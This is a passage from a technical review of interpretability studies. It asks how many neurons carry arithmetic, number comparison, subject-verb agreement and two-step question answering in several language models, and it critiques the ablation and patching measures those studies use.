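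To add the numbers, the model has to turn one clock hand by the angle of the other. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy both helices to the last token. MLPs 14 to 18 then build the helix of the sum, and MLPs 19 to 27 convert it into scores for possible answers. Adding two angles requires products, as in the identity

cos(x + y) = cos x · cos y − sin x · sin y

A neuron in GPT-J can't multiply two signals directly. It takes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a nonlinear function, so a product has to come from several neurons together. If neurons could square their input exactly, two would be enough for each product, because

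uv = [(u + v)² − (u − v)²] / 4

The four circles need 13 products in total, so 26 such ideal neurons could compute them. Real neurons approximate a square only over a limited range, and a model needs more of them for an accurate result. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that GPT-J relies on identities like this one but could not isolate the calculation.

Turning the sum into an answer also involves many neurons. Those with the largest direct effects typically raise and lower the scores of number tokens in waves. For a sum of 13, a neuron with period 2 might favour every odd number, and one with period 5 might favour 3, 8, 13 and 18. Neither singles out 13, but the combined waves can. In a simplified version with one equally strong wave for each of the four periods, the score at distance d from the right answer is

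cos(2πd/2) + cos(2πd/5) + cos(2πd/10) + cos(2πd/100)

The simplified score is 4 for the right answer, 1.12 for a number one away and 3.81 for a number ten away. GPT-J's mistakes fit this pattern. When it gave a wrong number, it was 10 too low in 45.7% of cases and 10 too high in 27.9%. The score is also 4 for a number 100 away, so the model needs something else to rule that number out. Many of GPT-J's neurons had output waves with a period of 200, which could do this.

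Ablating a few neurons from such a system slightly lowers the peak at the right answer, but that peak usually remains the highest. The effect would then be small because many neurons share the computation, and no backup would need to take over.

### When the logit rises and accuracy falls

Kantamneni and Tegmark used accuracy to decide how many neurons GPT-J needed because ablating some neurons improved the logit measure but reduced accuracy. They suggested that the ablation greatly helps some sums and leaves others unaffected, but did not investigate further.

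Their suggestion explains how the average lead can rise without any gain in accuracy. For accuracy to fall, the right answer must also lose its lead on some sums. Suppose the right answer leads by 1 logit on each of ten sums, and an ablation raises the lead by 3 on six of them and lowers it by 1.5 on the other four. The average lead rises by 1.2, but accuracy drops from 100% to 60%.

A second possible explanation is that this study's "logit difference" is the change in the right answer's own logit, with no wrong answer's logit subtracted, so a wrong answer could gain more. In the simplified wave model, suppose an ablation removes the wave with period 100 and also removes neurons that were opposing the wave with period 10, and that removing those neurons adds 1.5 at the period-10 wave's peaks. The right answer's score rises from 4 to 4.5, but the score of the number ten below it rises from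 3.81 to 4.5, so the two tie. Because GPT-J's logits tend to favour smaller numbers, the model would probably pick the wrong one.

The figure of 4,587 neurons therefore depends on using accuracy as the measure and 80% as the threshold. A threshold of 80% of the right answer's original logit could have given a different number, particularly because some neurons lower that logit.

### Finding the larger of two numbers

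In *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026) compared blocks with neurons more directly. They gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct an example and then a prompt such as "The maximum of 99 and 61 is". The model answered correctly for every pair of different two-digit numbers.

The corrupted prompt replaced the larger number with one smaller than both original numbers, such as 12 in place of 99, so the right answer became 61. When a patch from the clean run succeeded, the model answered 12, because the patch had transferred the position of the larger number, not its value. Hindupur and colleagues scored each patch by the percentage of prompts on which the model's next token was the first digit of the replacement number. Without a patch, this score is zero because the model answers correctly.

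The model compares the two numbers at the second number's token. An attention head in layer 14 copies the first number there, and each number then lies along its own direction in the residual stream. Some neurons in MLP 14 compare the numbers only within a limited range, and others detect that range. Neurons in MLP 15 combine these results into a comparison that works for all two-digit numbers. The answer lies along a single direction. Researchers have found similar one-dimensional channels in other tasks, including subject-verb agreement.

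The share explained by the plane follows directly from the patching scores. Each row of the table shows the result of changing one of the two numbers.

| Number changed | Score after patching the plane | Score after patching the whole vector | Share explained by the plane |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 81.0% | 82.5% | 98% |
| Second | 94.8% | 98.5% | 96% |

Two dimensions out of 3,584 thus have almost the same effect as the whole vector. But these shares depend on scoring only the first digit. If the model has to produce the complete replacement number, patching the plane succeeds on 94.0% of prompts in the second row and patching the whole vector on only 11.5%. Dividing the plane's score by the whole vector's would give a share explained of more than 800%. Patching the whole vector usually fails because the vector at that token also contains the last digit of the clean number. When the clean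 pair was 55 and 70 and the corrupted pair 55 and 33, the model answered 30, the first digit of 33 followed by the last digit of 70.

### Freezing blocks and freezing neurons

To find out how the plane affects the answer, Hindupur and colleagues patched the plane while freezing a block at its value from the unpatched corrupted run. They froze individual attention and MLP blocks in layers 14 to 16, and also MLPs 14 and 15 together. They measured the mediated fraction defined earlier, where T is 81.0 or 94.8 percentage points and T_S is the score that remains after freezing.

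Hindupur and colleagues then ranked the 37,888 neurons of MLPs 14 and 15 by attribution patching, adapted to estimate the effect of freezing each neuron during the patch. They measured the logit of the replacement number minus that of the other number, and took the gradient from the patched run. They calculated the ranking on 128 pairs of prompts and tested it on 400 others. For eight values of k between 1 and 3,000, they froze the top k neurons and compared the result with two random draws of k neurons.

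One ranking of neurons used changes to the first number, and another used changes to the second. Twelve neurons were in the top 20 of both, six from each MLP. Two random sets of 20 would share about 0.01 neurons on average, so the overlap is far larger than expected by chance. The overlap leaves out eight neurons from each top 20, which may matter when only one of the numbers changes.

The share of the block's effect that the 12 neurons explain would be

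(T − score with the 12 frozen) / (T − score with both MLPs frozen)

Hindupur and colleagues state T but show the scores after freezing only in graphs, so we can't calculate exactly what share of the patch's effect freezing removes. They say freezing the 12 neurons significantly reduces the patch's success. On 400 prompts, a fall from 81% to 71% would be more than three standard errors but only 12% of the patch's effect.

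Even an exact share would need careful interpretation, because the score depends on which answer ranks first, not on how far the logits move. Suppose a patch moves the replacement number from 6 logits behind to 2 ahead on every prompt, a change of 8. If the 12 neurons carried 3 of those 8 logits, freezing them would leave the replacement 1 behind. The score would fall to zero, giving a mediated fraction of 100%, although the neurons carried only 37.5% of the logit change. If they carried 1.5 logits, the replacement would still be 0.5 ahead and the mediated fraction would be zero. The study also defines a logit-based score, which is better suited to measuring how an effect divides among neurons, and uses it with the same 12 neurons when the model has to compare three numbers.

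Hindupur and colleagues also tested whether the model needs the 12 neurons when nothing is patched. They zeroed the neurons' activations, either at every token or only at the last token of the final number, while the model found the maximum of lists of 2 to 20 numbers. As a control, they zeroed two random sets of 12 neurons at every token. Zeroing the chosen neurons at only one token is more informative about comparison, since zeroing them everywhere could also disturb how the model reads the prompt. Two random sets are too few to show how unusual the chosen set is, because even if it does more damage than both, ranking the three sets gives a p-value of 1/3.

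Hindupur and colleagues argue mainly that these parts are sufficient. They do not claim that the parts are necessary, because the model may have other ways to reach the same answer.

### A small proportion of a large number

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, found a set of arithmetic neurons in Llama3-8B similar in size to the one in GPT-J. They patched individual neurons and selected those with the largest effects. The model needed about 200 neurons per layer, which they put at roughly 1.5%, to keep most of its performance when they mean-ablated the other neurons in the middle and late MLPs. This comes to 3,200 neurons for each of the four arithmetic operations, and roughly 45% of the important neurons for each operation were unique to it.

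The two studies disagree about what the neurons do. Nikankin and colleagues describe a collection of separate rules rather than a single algorithm. One neuron, for example, responds to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180 and raises the scores of numbers in that range. They assigned 91% of the 3,200 neurons to rules of this kind. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that their helix-based account fitted Llama3.1-8B less well than GPT-J, so the models may work differently. In both accounts, each answer depends on small contributions from many neurons.

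Addition was much more concentrated in a later Llama model. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as which month is six months after August. They found that the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. In layer 18, they identified 28 MLP neurons, about 0.2% of the layer's total, that take part in addition for months, weekdays, hours and ordinary numbers. The neurons form clusters with different periods. Goodfire's *a geometric calculator* describes each cluster as solving part of the problem, such as finding the remainder of the sum after division by 2 or by 5.

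Unlike GPT-J's neurons, those in this model's MLPs multiply two signals, which may be one reason fewer are enough to add angles. But the 28 neurons come from one layer and form the sum, whereas the sets of thousands also include neurons in later layers that turn a sum into an answer. Feucht and colleagues also steered the model towards a chosen sum by changing the position on the circles at layer 18. They had to make the circles ten times larger than normal to do this, and suggest that these features alone may not fully override what later layers compute.

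The table compares the sets. The row for attention heads comes from the addition study, which also patched GPT-J's heads.

| Study and model | Set | Proportion | Result for the set |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, GPT-J | 17 heads | 3.8% of all heads | 80% of the effect of patching all heads |
| Same | 4,587 neurons | 1% of all neurons | 80% of sums right with the rest ablated |
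| Same | 693 neurons | 0.15% of all neurons | 80% of the direct effect of the 4,587 |
| Nikankin and colleagues, Llama3-8B | 3,200 neurons per operation | About 1.5% of each layer used | High faithfulness |
| Feucht and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B | 28 neurons | About 0.2% of one layer | Clusters that compute parts of the sum |
| Hindupur and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | 12 neurons | 0.03% of two layers | Freezing them weakens the plane's effect |

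The 17 heads make up nearly four times as large a share of the model's heads as the 4,587 neurons do of its neurons, but there are far fewer of them. Kantamneni and Tegmark could rank the top 20 heads, sort them into those that carry the two numbers, those that output the sum and those that do both, and test that sorting. The neurons are too numerous to examine individually this way, so the study automatically fitted a formula to each one. When the fitted values replaced the real ones, the model kept about 75% of its accuracy.

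If 1% of neurons are enough for a task, the other 99% can be replaced by averages while keeping most of the performance, but a top-20 ablation won't necessarily capture the task. In GPT-J, the 11 addition layers contain about 3,400 of the 4,587 selected neurons, or around 310 per layer. Twenty neurons from one of those layers would be about 6% of that layer's selected neurons and 0.4% of the full set.

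## Subject-verb agreement carried by few neurons

GPT-J used thousands of neurons to add two numbers, but a model needs far fewer to choose between "is" and "are". Experiments on that choice give the strongest evidence that a small group of MLP neurons can carry nearly all of the MLPs' contribution to a behaviour. An earlier study of the same task needed about 1,500 neurons to explain half of it. The later experiments used a different model, but they also defined and ranked neurons differently.

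### The task

An English verb agrees with its subject in number, even when another noun comes between them. In "The keys to the cabinet are", the verb must match "keys", not "cabinet". Researchers test this with minimal pairs, which are pairs of prompts that differ only in whether one noun is singular or plural. They measure the logit difference between the correct and incorrect verb forms.

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, built a benchmark from four kinds of pair.

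| Subtask | Prompt and right verb | Partner prompt and right verb |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | The parents / are | The parent / is |
| Within a relative clause | The athlete that the managers / like | The athlete that the manager / likes |
| Across a relative clause | The athlete that the managers like / does | The athletes that the managers like / do |
| Across a prepositional phrase | The secretaries near the cars / have | The secretary near the cars / has |

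The two prompts differ only in grammatical number, so the experiments measure how a model uses number, not how it predicts that a verb comes next. Prompts this similar also tend to keep interactions between units small, as they did for the heads in GPT-2 small, so they suit methods that score units one at a time.

### Neurons before and after the output projection

Marks and colleagues studied Pythia-70M, a model with 70 million parameters, and compared two kinds of unit. One was the feature of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that learns to rewrite an activation vector x as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

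x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b + ε

Each v is the direction of one feature, and each f is that feature's activation, which is usually zero. The term b is the same for every input, and ε is the error, the part of x that the autoencoder fails to reproduce. The dictionaries had 64 times as many features as x had coordinates. The other kind of unit was a single coordinate of x, which Marks and colleagues called a neuron.

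They ranked feature nodes and neurons by integrated gradients, kept the top-ranked units of each kind and mean-ablated the rest. Fewer than 100 feature nodes explained most of the model's performance, while explaining half took around 1,500 neurons. In the reverse test, ablating a few feature nodes eliminated the model's performance, while doing the same with neurons required ablating hundreds.

In this experiment, x was always the output of an attention layer, the output of an MLP or the residual stream. The experiment did not include MLP activations after the nonlinearity and before the output projection, which are neurons in the usual sense. These numbers therefore may not show that agreement is spread across many neurons.

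The comparison also favoured the features, because a circuit could include the error ε, a whole vector, as a single node. Marks and colleagues point out that error nodes can't be fairly compared with neurons. When they removed the error nodes for the residual stream, the model's best achievable performance fell sharply.

Arora and colleagues ran the benchmark on a larger model, Llama 3.1 8B, and tested both MLP activations and MLP outputs. For each subtask, they ranked units on 300 training pairs and evaluated the resulting circuits on 40 other pairs. They treated each neuron at each token position as a separate node. The model has 14,336 neurons in each of its 32 layers, so a five-token prompt has about 2.3 million nodes.

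When both were scored with integrated gradients, circuits made of MLP activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of MLP outputs. This was despite there being more activations to choose from than the 4,096 coordinates of an MLP's output.

The output projection can explain much of this difference. A neuron with activation h adds h·w to the residual stream, where w is a fixed vector with 4,096 entries. If gⱼ is the rate at which the output measure changes with coordinate j of the stream, then to a first approximation the neuron's effect is

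h · (g₁w₁ + g₂w₂ + … + g₄₀₉₆w₄₀₉₆)

Suppose one neuron produces a layer's entire effect, and the layer's 4,096 output coordinates contribute equally to it. A researcher who ranks neurons will find the whole effect in one of them, while a researcher who ranks output coordinates will find only 0.5% of the same effect in the top 20 and will need 2,048 to account for half. Real contributions are unequal and some are negative, so the difference will usually be smaller.

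Arora and colleagues suggest that the model's computation lines up with neurons because the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately, which encourages distinct roles for individual neurons. No such operation acts on the separate coordinates of an MLP's output. The scores are consistent with this hypothesis. Scores for MLP activations were more spread out than those for the other units and included more extreme values, so fewer units could add up to the same total.

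This result is a more specific version of the earlier warning that the neuron may be the wrong unit. A flat ranking of output coordinates is weak evidence that a computation is distributed, because the output projection flattens the ranking even when only one neuron is active.

### A better ranking and about 200 neurons

With integrated gradients, circuits of neurons were still somewhat larger than circuits of SAE features. Arora and colleagues changed only the ranking method, replacing integrated gradients with RelP, which freezes parts of the nonlinear operations during the backward pass. They still tested every circuit on the original model. With RelP, about 200 neurons gave what they describe as near-perfect faithfulness and completeness, and the size gap between neuron and feature circuits closed. Part of the computation's apparent spread across neurons had therefore come from selecting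 the neurons poorly.

RelP's advantage in Llama was largest for neurons, and it made less difference for other units. It slightly improved circuits of SAE features for MLP outputs but not for the residual stream. In Pythia-70M, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues found that RelP and integrated gradients identified feature circuits of comparable faithfulness. On a benchmark of circuits made from attention heads and whole MLPs, RelP and a version of attribution patching had the same average error over five tasks.

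Completeness is 1 minus the share of the component that is explained. The component here is all the MLP neurons together, so a score near 0 means that the 200 neurons account for close to 100% of it.

Together with faithfulness near 1, this also rules out a large interaction between the 200 neurons and the rest. Ablating the other neurons changes little, whether the 200 are intact or already ablated. By contrast, the heads outside the indirect-object circuit interacted strongly with those inside it.

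This is much stronger evidence than a comparison with random neurons could provide, but the 200 neurons are enough only when the attention heads are also working. The circuits contained only MLP neurons, so the heads kept moving information between tokens throughout.

Mean ablation also preserves whatever the prompts have in common. Marks and colleagues describe a fully ablated model as having information about the task but not the specific input. The 200 neurons therefore carry the difference between singular and plural in sentences of a known form. Producing a grammatical sentence without that shared information would require many more neurons.

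A set of 200 is also ten times the size of a top-20 set. For sentences with a prepositional phrase, Arora and colleagues list scores for a circuit of 500 nodes. These estimated effects decline gradually, from 0.52 logits for the highest-scoring node to 0.11 for the twentieth, so removing the first 20 could have a large effect and still leave a substantial part of the behaviour. Some nodes are the same neuron at different positions. For example, one neuron in layer 19 appears at the subject, the preposition and the final noun.

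The neurons' activity fits the task. At the subject, the highest-scoring neurons are mainly in the middle layers, and one responds to plural nouns in several languages. At the final noun, most are in late layers and respond to cues about whether the coming verb will be singular or plural.

The main result held when Arora and colleagues varied the setup. MLP activations still gave much smaller circuits than MLP outputs in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. They also remained the most compact unit in Llama when the ranking used only the original prompt of each pair, and when zero ablation replaced mean ablation.

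Few neurons carry subject-verb agreement, but a complete account of how they influence one another would be very long. Arora and colleagues had to keep about 100,000 links among 1,000 candidate neurons for a circuit defined by those links to pass 80% faithfulness.

### The same method early and late in training

Whether the top-attributed neurons explain only a small share of the computation can also depend on when in training a researcher examines the model. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) tracked subject-verb agreement during the training of Pythia-1B and ten separately trained copies of Pythia-410M. The makers of these models saved checkpoints (copies of the weights) during training, up to the final step, 143,000.

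The prompts had a prepositional phrase between subject and verb, as in "The guard near the doctors". Yao and colleagues ranked MLP neurons by RelP on 400 training pairs and tested them on 192 others. They measured a gap G, the log probability of one verb form minus that of the other, which equals their logit difference. If the base sentence has gap G_b and its partner has gap G_s, then

necessity = (G_b − G after mean-ablating the set) / G_b

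sufficiency = (G_b − G after giving the set its values from the partner) / (G_b − G_s)

Necessity is 100% when the model no longer prefers either form. Sufficiency is 100% when the model's preference matches the one it has for the partner sentence. In a purely additive system with equally strong singular and plural preferences, the two scores would normally agree, because swapping a set's values moves the output twice as far as averaging them, and the denominator for sufficiency is also twice as large.

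Pythia-1B had learned the task by step 2,000, when it chose the right verb for both members of 99.0% of pairs, compared with 94.8% at the end of training. The average gap rose slightly, from 3.21 to 3.48. The table shows that the neurons behind this behaviour changed much more.

| Pythia-1B | Step 2,000 | Step 143,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 99.0% | 94.8% |
| Top 16 neurons' share of the gain in necessity | 12% | 52% |
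| Top 16 neurons' share of the gain in sufficiency | 18% | 65% |
| Subject neurons needed for 50% on both measures | 555 | 31 |

The "gain" in the second and third rows needs some explanation. Yao and colleagues first intervened on the leading attention heads alone, then on the heads together with the 1,024 highest-ranked neurons. The increase from the first score to the second is the gain. For either measure M,

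top-16 share = [M(heads + top 16) − M(heads)] / [M(heads + top 1,024) − M(heads)]

At step 143,000, the heads and all 1,024 neurons together were 97.6% necessary. The leading head was 67% necessary on its own. If that head was the heads-only baseline, the neurons added about 31 percentage points, and the top 16 neurons supplied about 16 of those, raising the total to 83%. The 52% reported for the top 16 is their share of what the neurons added, not of the model's whole preference for the right verb.

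At step 2,000, the heads and 1,024 neurons together were 89.4% necessary. The top two heads scored at least 49% and 31%, respectively, on both measures. If the baseline included both heads and their effects were roughly additive, the neurons could add only about 9 points, and the top 16 supplied about 1 of those points. The gain from adding neurons therefore probably differed greatly between the two checkpoints, which the top-16 shares don't show.

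The gain also leaves out much of what the neurons do. If a neuron at the subject affects the verb only through a head, swapping the head's output between the two sentences already transfers the neuron's signal. Swapping the neuron as well then adds nothing, so the neuron's effect is counted entirely as the head's.

The last row of the table avoids this problem because it comes from testing neurons without intervening on any heads. Yao and colleagues took the highest-ranked neurons at the subject and looked for the smallest number that were at least 50% necessary and 50% sufficient. They tested only powers of two and interpolated between them, so a value of 555 means that 512 neurons were too few and 1,024 were enough. At the end of training, 16 neurons were too few and 32 were enough.

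Ablating the top 20 subject neurons at step 2,000 would have shown that they contributed little to subject-verb agreement, while ablating the top 20 at step 143,000 would have shown that they accounted for a large part of it. The architecture, ranking method and sentences would have been the same, and the model would have been highly accurate at both steps.

The share at step 2,000 may be low partly because RelP ranks neurons less accurately at that stage, in which case a different ranking could find a smaller set. Yao and colleagues had scored each neuron without counting its influence through other MLPs. When they repeated the test with that influence included, the top 16's shares were 11% and 16% at step 2,000, and 55% and 66% at step 143,000, which makes poor selection a less likely explanation. However, they report agreement between RelP and integrated gradients only for the final checkpoint,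 and nobody has searched for neurons jointly at the early one, so 555 is best read as an upper limit on the size of the smallest adequate set.

The count fell unevenly. Pythia-1B needed 21 subject neurons at step 18,000, 41 at step 50,000 and 31 at the end. With a threshold of 70%, the number rose again at the last checkpoint. Yao and colleagues think this happened because the model had come to rely more on neurons at the last token, which the count excludes. But 20 of the 21 neurons from step 18,000 were also in the set at step 50,000, and 18 were in the final set, so a concentrated group seems to have emerged from within a larger one.

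Most copies of Pythia-410M followed the same pattern. In the eight that trained normally, the number of subject neurons needed fell from between 345 and 766 at step 2,000 to between 6 and 58 at the end, so the final number still varied about tenfold between copies. The other two had sudden setbacks in training, and their numbers rose again. In one, the number rose from 35 at step 50,000 to 255 at the end, and only one of the original 35 neurons was still in the set.

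The most important attention heads also changed during training. In Pythia-1B, two heads in layer 15 carried most of the signal at first. By step 18,000, head L13H7 had become the most important, and it remained so. Neurons that had sent information to one of the layer 15 heads, or received information from it, gradually switched to L13H7. In six of the ten copies of Pythia-410M, the most important head at the end of training also differed from the one at step 2,000.

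### Eighteen neurons and one head

Yao and colleagues then looked for a minimal circuit in the final Pythia-1B and got down to 18 neurons and the attention head L13H7. Ten of the neurons act at the subject, in layers 1 to 12, and the other eight act at the last token, in layers 14 and 15.

The ten subject neurons detect plurals. Their average activations ranged from 1.0 to 3.6 on plural nouns and stayed close to zero on singular nouns and words that aren't nouns. Attention head L13H7 copies this information to the last token, where three of the neurons increase the model's preference for the correct verb and five decrease it.

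The whole scope in the table below is everything on this route that the circuit could have included. It consists of L13H7 and all the MLP neurons at the same positions and in the same range of layers, about 115,000 in total.

| Set | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| L13H7 alone | 67% | 68% |
| L13H7 and 18 neurons | 78% | 83% |
| Whole scope | 83% | 88% |

Dividing the second row by the third gives a share explained of about 94% on either measure. That is very high for such a small set, but L13H7 alone accounts for 80% of the scope's necessity and 77% of its sufficiency. The 18 neurons supply 68% of the remaining necessity and 75% of the remaining sufficiency. These are good results for 18 neurons out of 115,000, but they apply only to the roughly one-fifth of the effect that L13H7 does not account for.

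Yao and colleagues do not report a score for the 18 neurons without the head. It could be higher than the 11 and 15 points that the neurons add to the head's score, because the ten subject neurons work largely through the head. But those ten would probably fall short of 50% on at least one measure, since the 16 highest-ranked subject neurons did in the earlier count.

Yao and colleagues also excluded the first MLP layer, layer 0, from the scope because ablating it at the subject did widespread damage. This ablation raised the loss on the correct verb by 0.82, which divides the verb's typical probability by about 2.3. The same ablation in layer 5 left the loss almost unchanged. They suggest that layer 0 may construct the information about grammatical number that the circuit then transports. The scope also leaves out neurons at the preposition and a second head, L15H2, both of which carry some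 of the signal. The 94% is therefore a share of only one of the routes the model uses to make verbs agree.

Yao and colleagues assembled the set partly by hand. They began with 21 candidates, most from the RelP ranking and a few chosen because their outputs pointed along a direction that carried grammatical number. They then removed three that made little difference on the training pairs. They acknowledge that this took several judgement calls and that a smaller or better set may exist.

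Hand-picking the neurons is less of a concern than it might seem. The circuit was tested on separate pairs, and all 18 neurons ranked in the top 35 by both RelP and integrated gradients, so an automatic ranking would have found them quickly. The neurons were also not chosen to maximise the scores. Ablating the five opposing neurons together widened the gap by 24.7%, so a search for the highest necessity would probably have left them out, but including them gives a better picture of what the model does.

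Yao and colleagues also tested the neurons outside the circuit by replacing the activations of all such neurons in the scope with values from unrelated sentences. The gap was 3.68 when the subject of the unrelated sentence had the same grammatical number as the original subject and 3.54 when it had the opposite number. This difference of 0.14 is about 2% of the distance between the model's singular and plural preferences, so the remaining neurons had almost no separate influence on the choice of verb while the circuit was working.

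The circuit also worked on sentences that Yao and colleagues had not used to find it. On 80 examples from Wikipedia it was 73% necessary and 82% sufficient, and on two kinds of sentence with relative clauses the scores ranged from 76% to 89%. Sufficiency stayed above 80% with new subjects and with new verbs. But when an adverb came just before the verb, as in "The guard near the doctors often", sufficiency fell to 42%. The model's own preference was as strong as before, so something outside the circuit must have contributed more to it. Perhaps the neurons at the last token respond mainly when that token is a noun.

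### One direction inside the head

The output of L13H7 is a vector of 256 numbers. Yao and colleagues used a method called distributed alignment search to find out how much of this vector agreement needs. It learns a direction v by training on pairs of sentences, so that exchanging only the component along v switches the verb. To measure necessity, they replaced that component with its average:

x′ = x + (x̄·v − x·v) v

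where x is the head's output on one sentence and x̄ is its average output. The other 255 dimensions keep their original values.

This single direction had a necessity of 70.9%, measured by averaging it, and a sufficiency of 71.5%, measured by exchanging it. Both were slightly higher than for the whole head. When the direction was kept and the other 255 dimensions were changed instead, necessity was −4.5% and sufficiency −3.3%, so the model's preference for the right verb became slightly stronger. The rest of the head's output seems to weaken agreement slightly, which would explain why one direction can have a larger effect than the whole head.

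The reverse test matters because the training rewards any direction that changes the verb, even one the model doesn't normally rely on. If L13H7 had also been sending number information along other directions, averaging those directions should have weakened the preference.

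## Two-step questions whose answer several neuron groups can flip

A two-step question requires a model to find an intermediate answer, often called the bridge, and then use it to reach the final answer. For the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the bridge is Texas and the answer is Austin. Small groups of neurons can change a model's answers to such questions. But several different groups may have the same effect, and we can't tell from a changed answer how much of the computation any of them performs.

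### Two demonstrations

Arora and colleagues studied this city-state-capital task in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct. An earlier case study had used transcoders, which are separately trained networks that imitate a model's MLPs using units meant to be easier to interpret. They repeated that study with the model's own neurons and got similar results. Small sets of neurons encoded single steps, such as getting from a city to its state. Steering these sets (deliberately changing their activations) changed the model's output.

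Questions with an intermediate step allow a stricter test than deletion. If a set of neurons represents Texas, replacing its activations with those it has for California should change the answer from Austin to Sacramento, which damage to the model alone would be unlikely to do. Success would show that the set can control the second step, but not that it carries all the information the second step normally uses.

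The other demonstration comes from Goodfire, an AI startup. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay that he presents as a working hypothesis, Cammarata argues that a network's own neurons are legible, so researchers can study them directly instead of first training a second model to untangle them. In one of his examples, the 32-billion-parameter model Qwen3-32B answers "Scar" to a riddle about the Pride Lands, the setting of *The Lion King*.

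*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) reports the effect of removing a group of 18 neurons taken from an attribution graph, a map of the estimated influences between a model's units on a prompt. Removing the group lowered the probability of "Scar" to 0.24, and the model answered "Simba". Removing 18 random neurons from the same layers left the probability at 0.91. The odds of "Scar" were therefore about 1 to 3 with the chosen neurons removed and about 10 to 1 with the random ones removed, a difference of a factor of 32.

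That is a large effect for 18 neurons, but it does not show what share of the computation they explain. Yavuz adds that the essay does not report how Cammarata chose the size of the group, what intervention removed the neurons, or how smaller parts of the group behave. The intervention matters because some replacement values push a unit well beyond its value on a contrasting prompt, as the doses in the indirect-object circuit showed.

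The switch to "Simba" suggests that the model completed the first step but not the second. But it would also happen if the 18 neurons simply made the word "Scar" more likely and "Simba" was the model's second choice. Yavuz found that small models typically answer with the bridge when they get a two-step question wrong. For example, they may say "Denmark" when asked for the capital of the country where *Hamlet* is set. Weakening the right answer by any means could therefore make the bridge the model's top answer.

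Cammarata's wider claim does not depend on this example, and there can still be very many legible neurons. The pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, kept only the most active neurons in each layer on each token and looked for the smallest share that raised a model's loss by no more than 2.9%. Within the Gemma 3 family, that share fell from 37.9% to 21.5% as models grew, but the largest model still needed about twenty times as many neurons per token as the smallest. These figures are for predicting text in general, and ranking neurons by a better measure than activity might reduce them. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind worries that researchers may understand some of what a neuron does without being able to guarantee a complete picture, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*.

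### Patching twelve neurons

Yavuz tried to find out how much of such a group is needed to change an answer. He used three models small enough for thousands of interventions (Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-3-1B) and wrote 20 two-step questions, such as who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. Each question also has two single-step versions, and the answer to the first is the bridge. For example, "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" should give "Simba".

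The models answered almost all the single-step questions but only 11 or 12 of the 20 two-step ones. Yavuz kept a two-step question for a given model if the model answered it and both of its single steps correctly, with a margin of at least 1 logit. The margin is the logit of the answer's first token minus the logit of the bridge's first token. If m₀ is the margin in the intact model and Δ(S) is how much patching a set S lowers it, the answer flips when Δ(S) / m₀ is greater than 1, because the model then prefers the bridge.

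Yavuz copied activations from the first single-step question into the two-step question, only at the last token, from which the model produces its answer. For each question, he used attribution patching to rank neurons by estimated effect, then patched the top 300 one at a time. He kept the six with the largest measured effects and added the next six by estimated effect, so that neurons with weak individual effects could be included. He then measured all 2¹² = 4,096 subsets of these twelve neurons, including the empty one.

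| | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions tested | 11 | 11 | 10 |
| Flipped by all 12 neurons | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Written answer begins with the bridge | 9 | 9 | 8 |
| Flipped by 12 random neurons | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Median Δ / m₀ for all 12 neurons | 1.52 | 1.89 | 1.82 |
| Smallest flipping subset, by question | 1, 2, 4, 4, 4, 4, 5, 5, 6, 6 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 4, 5, 8 | 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 7 |
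| Flipped questions with disjoint flipping subsets | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 7 of 8 |

The random control used 32 groups of neurons, one per question and model, matched by layer. None flipped the answer, so the chosen neurons are far from typical. If the draws were independent, this result would rule out a flip rate above about 9% for random groups, with 95% confidence.

### What the flipped answers contain

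After patching, Qwen3-1.7B answered "Simba" to the *Lion King* question, "Spain" when asked for a language, and "Beethoven" when asked for the composer's native language. These are correct answers to the single-step questions that supplied the activations, though they don't fit the questions the model was asked.

That makes the flips hard to interpret as evidence about an intermediate step. In the source run, "Simba" is the bridge of the longer question, but it is also the word the model is about to produce. Patching neurons at the last token would bring "Simba" to the top whether they carry the result of the first step or only raise the score of "Simba" as an output. A researcher could separate these possibilities by copying in a different bridge and checking whether the model gives the matching final answer, as in the test with California and Sacramento.

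The patch also raised the bridge by a median of 4.1 logits and lowered the right answer by a median of 3.7. For each question, Yavuz selected a second group of 12 neurons by the estimated effect of setting them to zero. Zeroing these lowered the right answer by a median of 5.4 logits and raised the bridge by 2.7. In Qwen3-1.7B, the bridge gained only 0.5, yet six of the 11 written answers still began with it, including "Simba". A model can thus switch to the bridge mainly because the right answer's logit fell, which makes the alternative explanation of Goodfire's result plausible.

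Yavuz also patched the first group with activations from an unrelated two-step question. This should not promote "Simba", but it lowered the margin by a median of 85% in Qwen3-1.7B, 92% in Llama-3.2-1B and 85% in Gemma-3-1B. These drops are about half as large as those from patching with the matching question. They are also close to the drop expected from erasing everything that distinguishes the answer from the bridge, which would leave a margin near zero.

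The medians suggest that an unrelated patch can bring a typical question close to flipping, and that the matching bridge supplies the rest of the change needed. The size of each part is uncertain. For Qwen3-1.7B, the 95% interval for the unrelated patch runs from 2% to 140% of the margin. The two patches also differ in more than the bridge, because one comes from a single-step question and the other from a two-step question. A closer control would use a single-step question about another subject.

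### Why a flip does not measure a share

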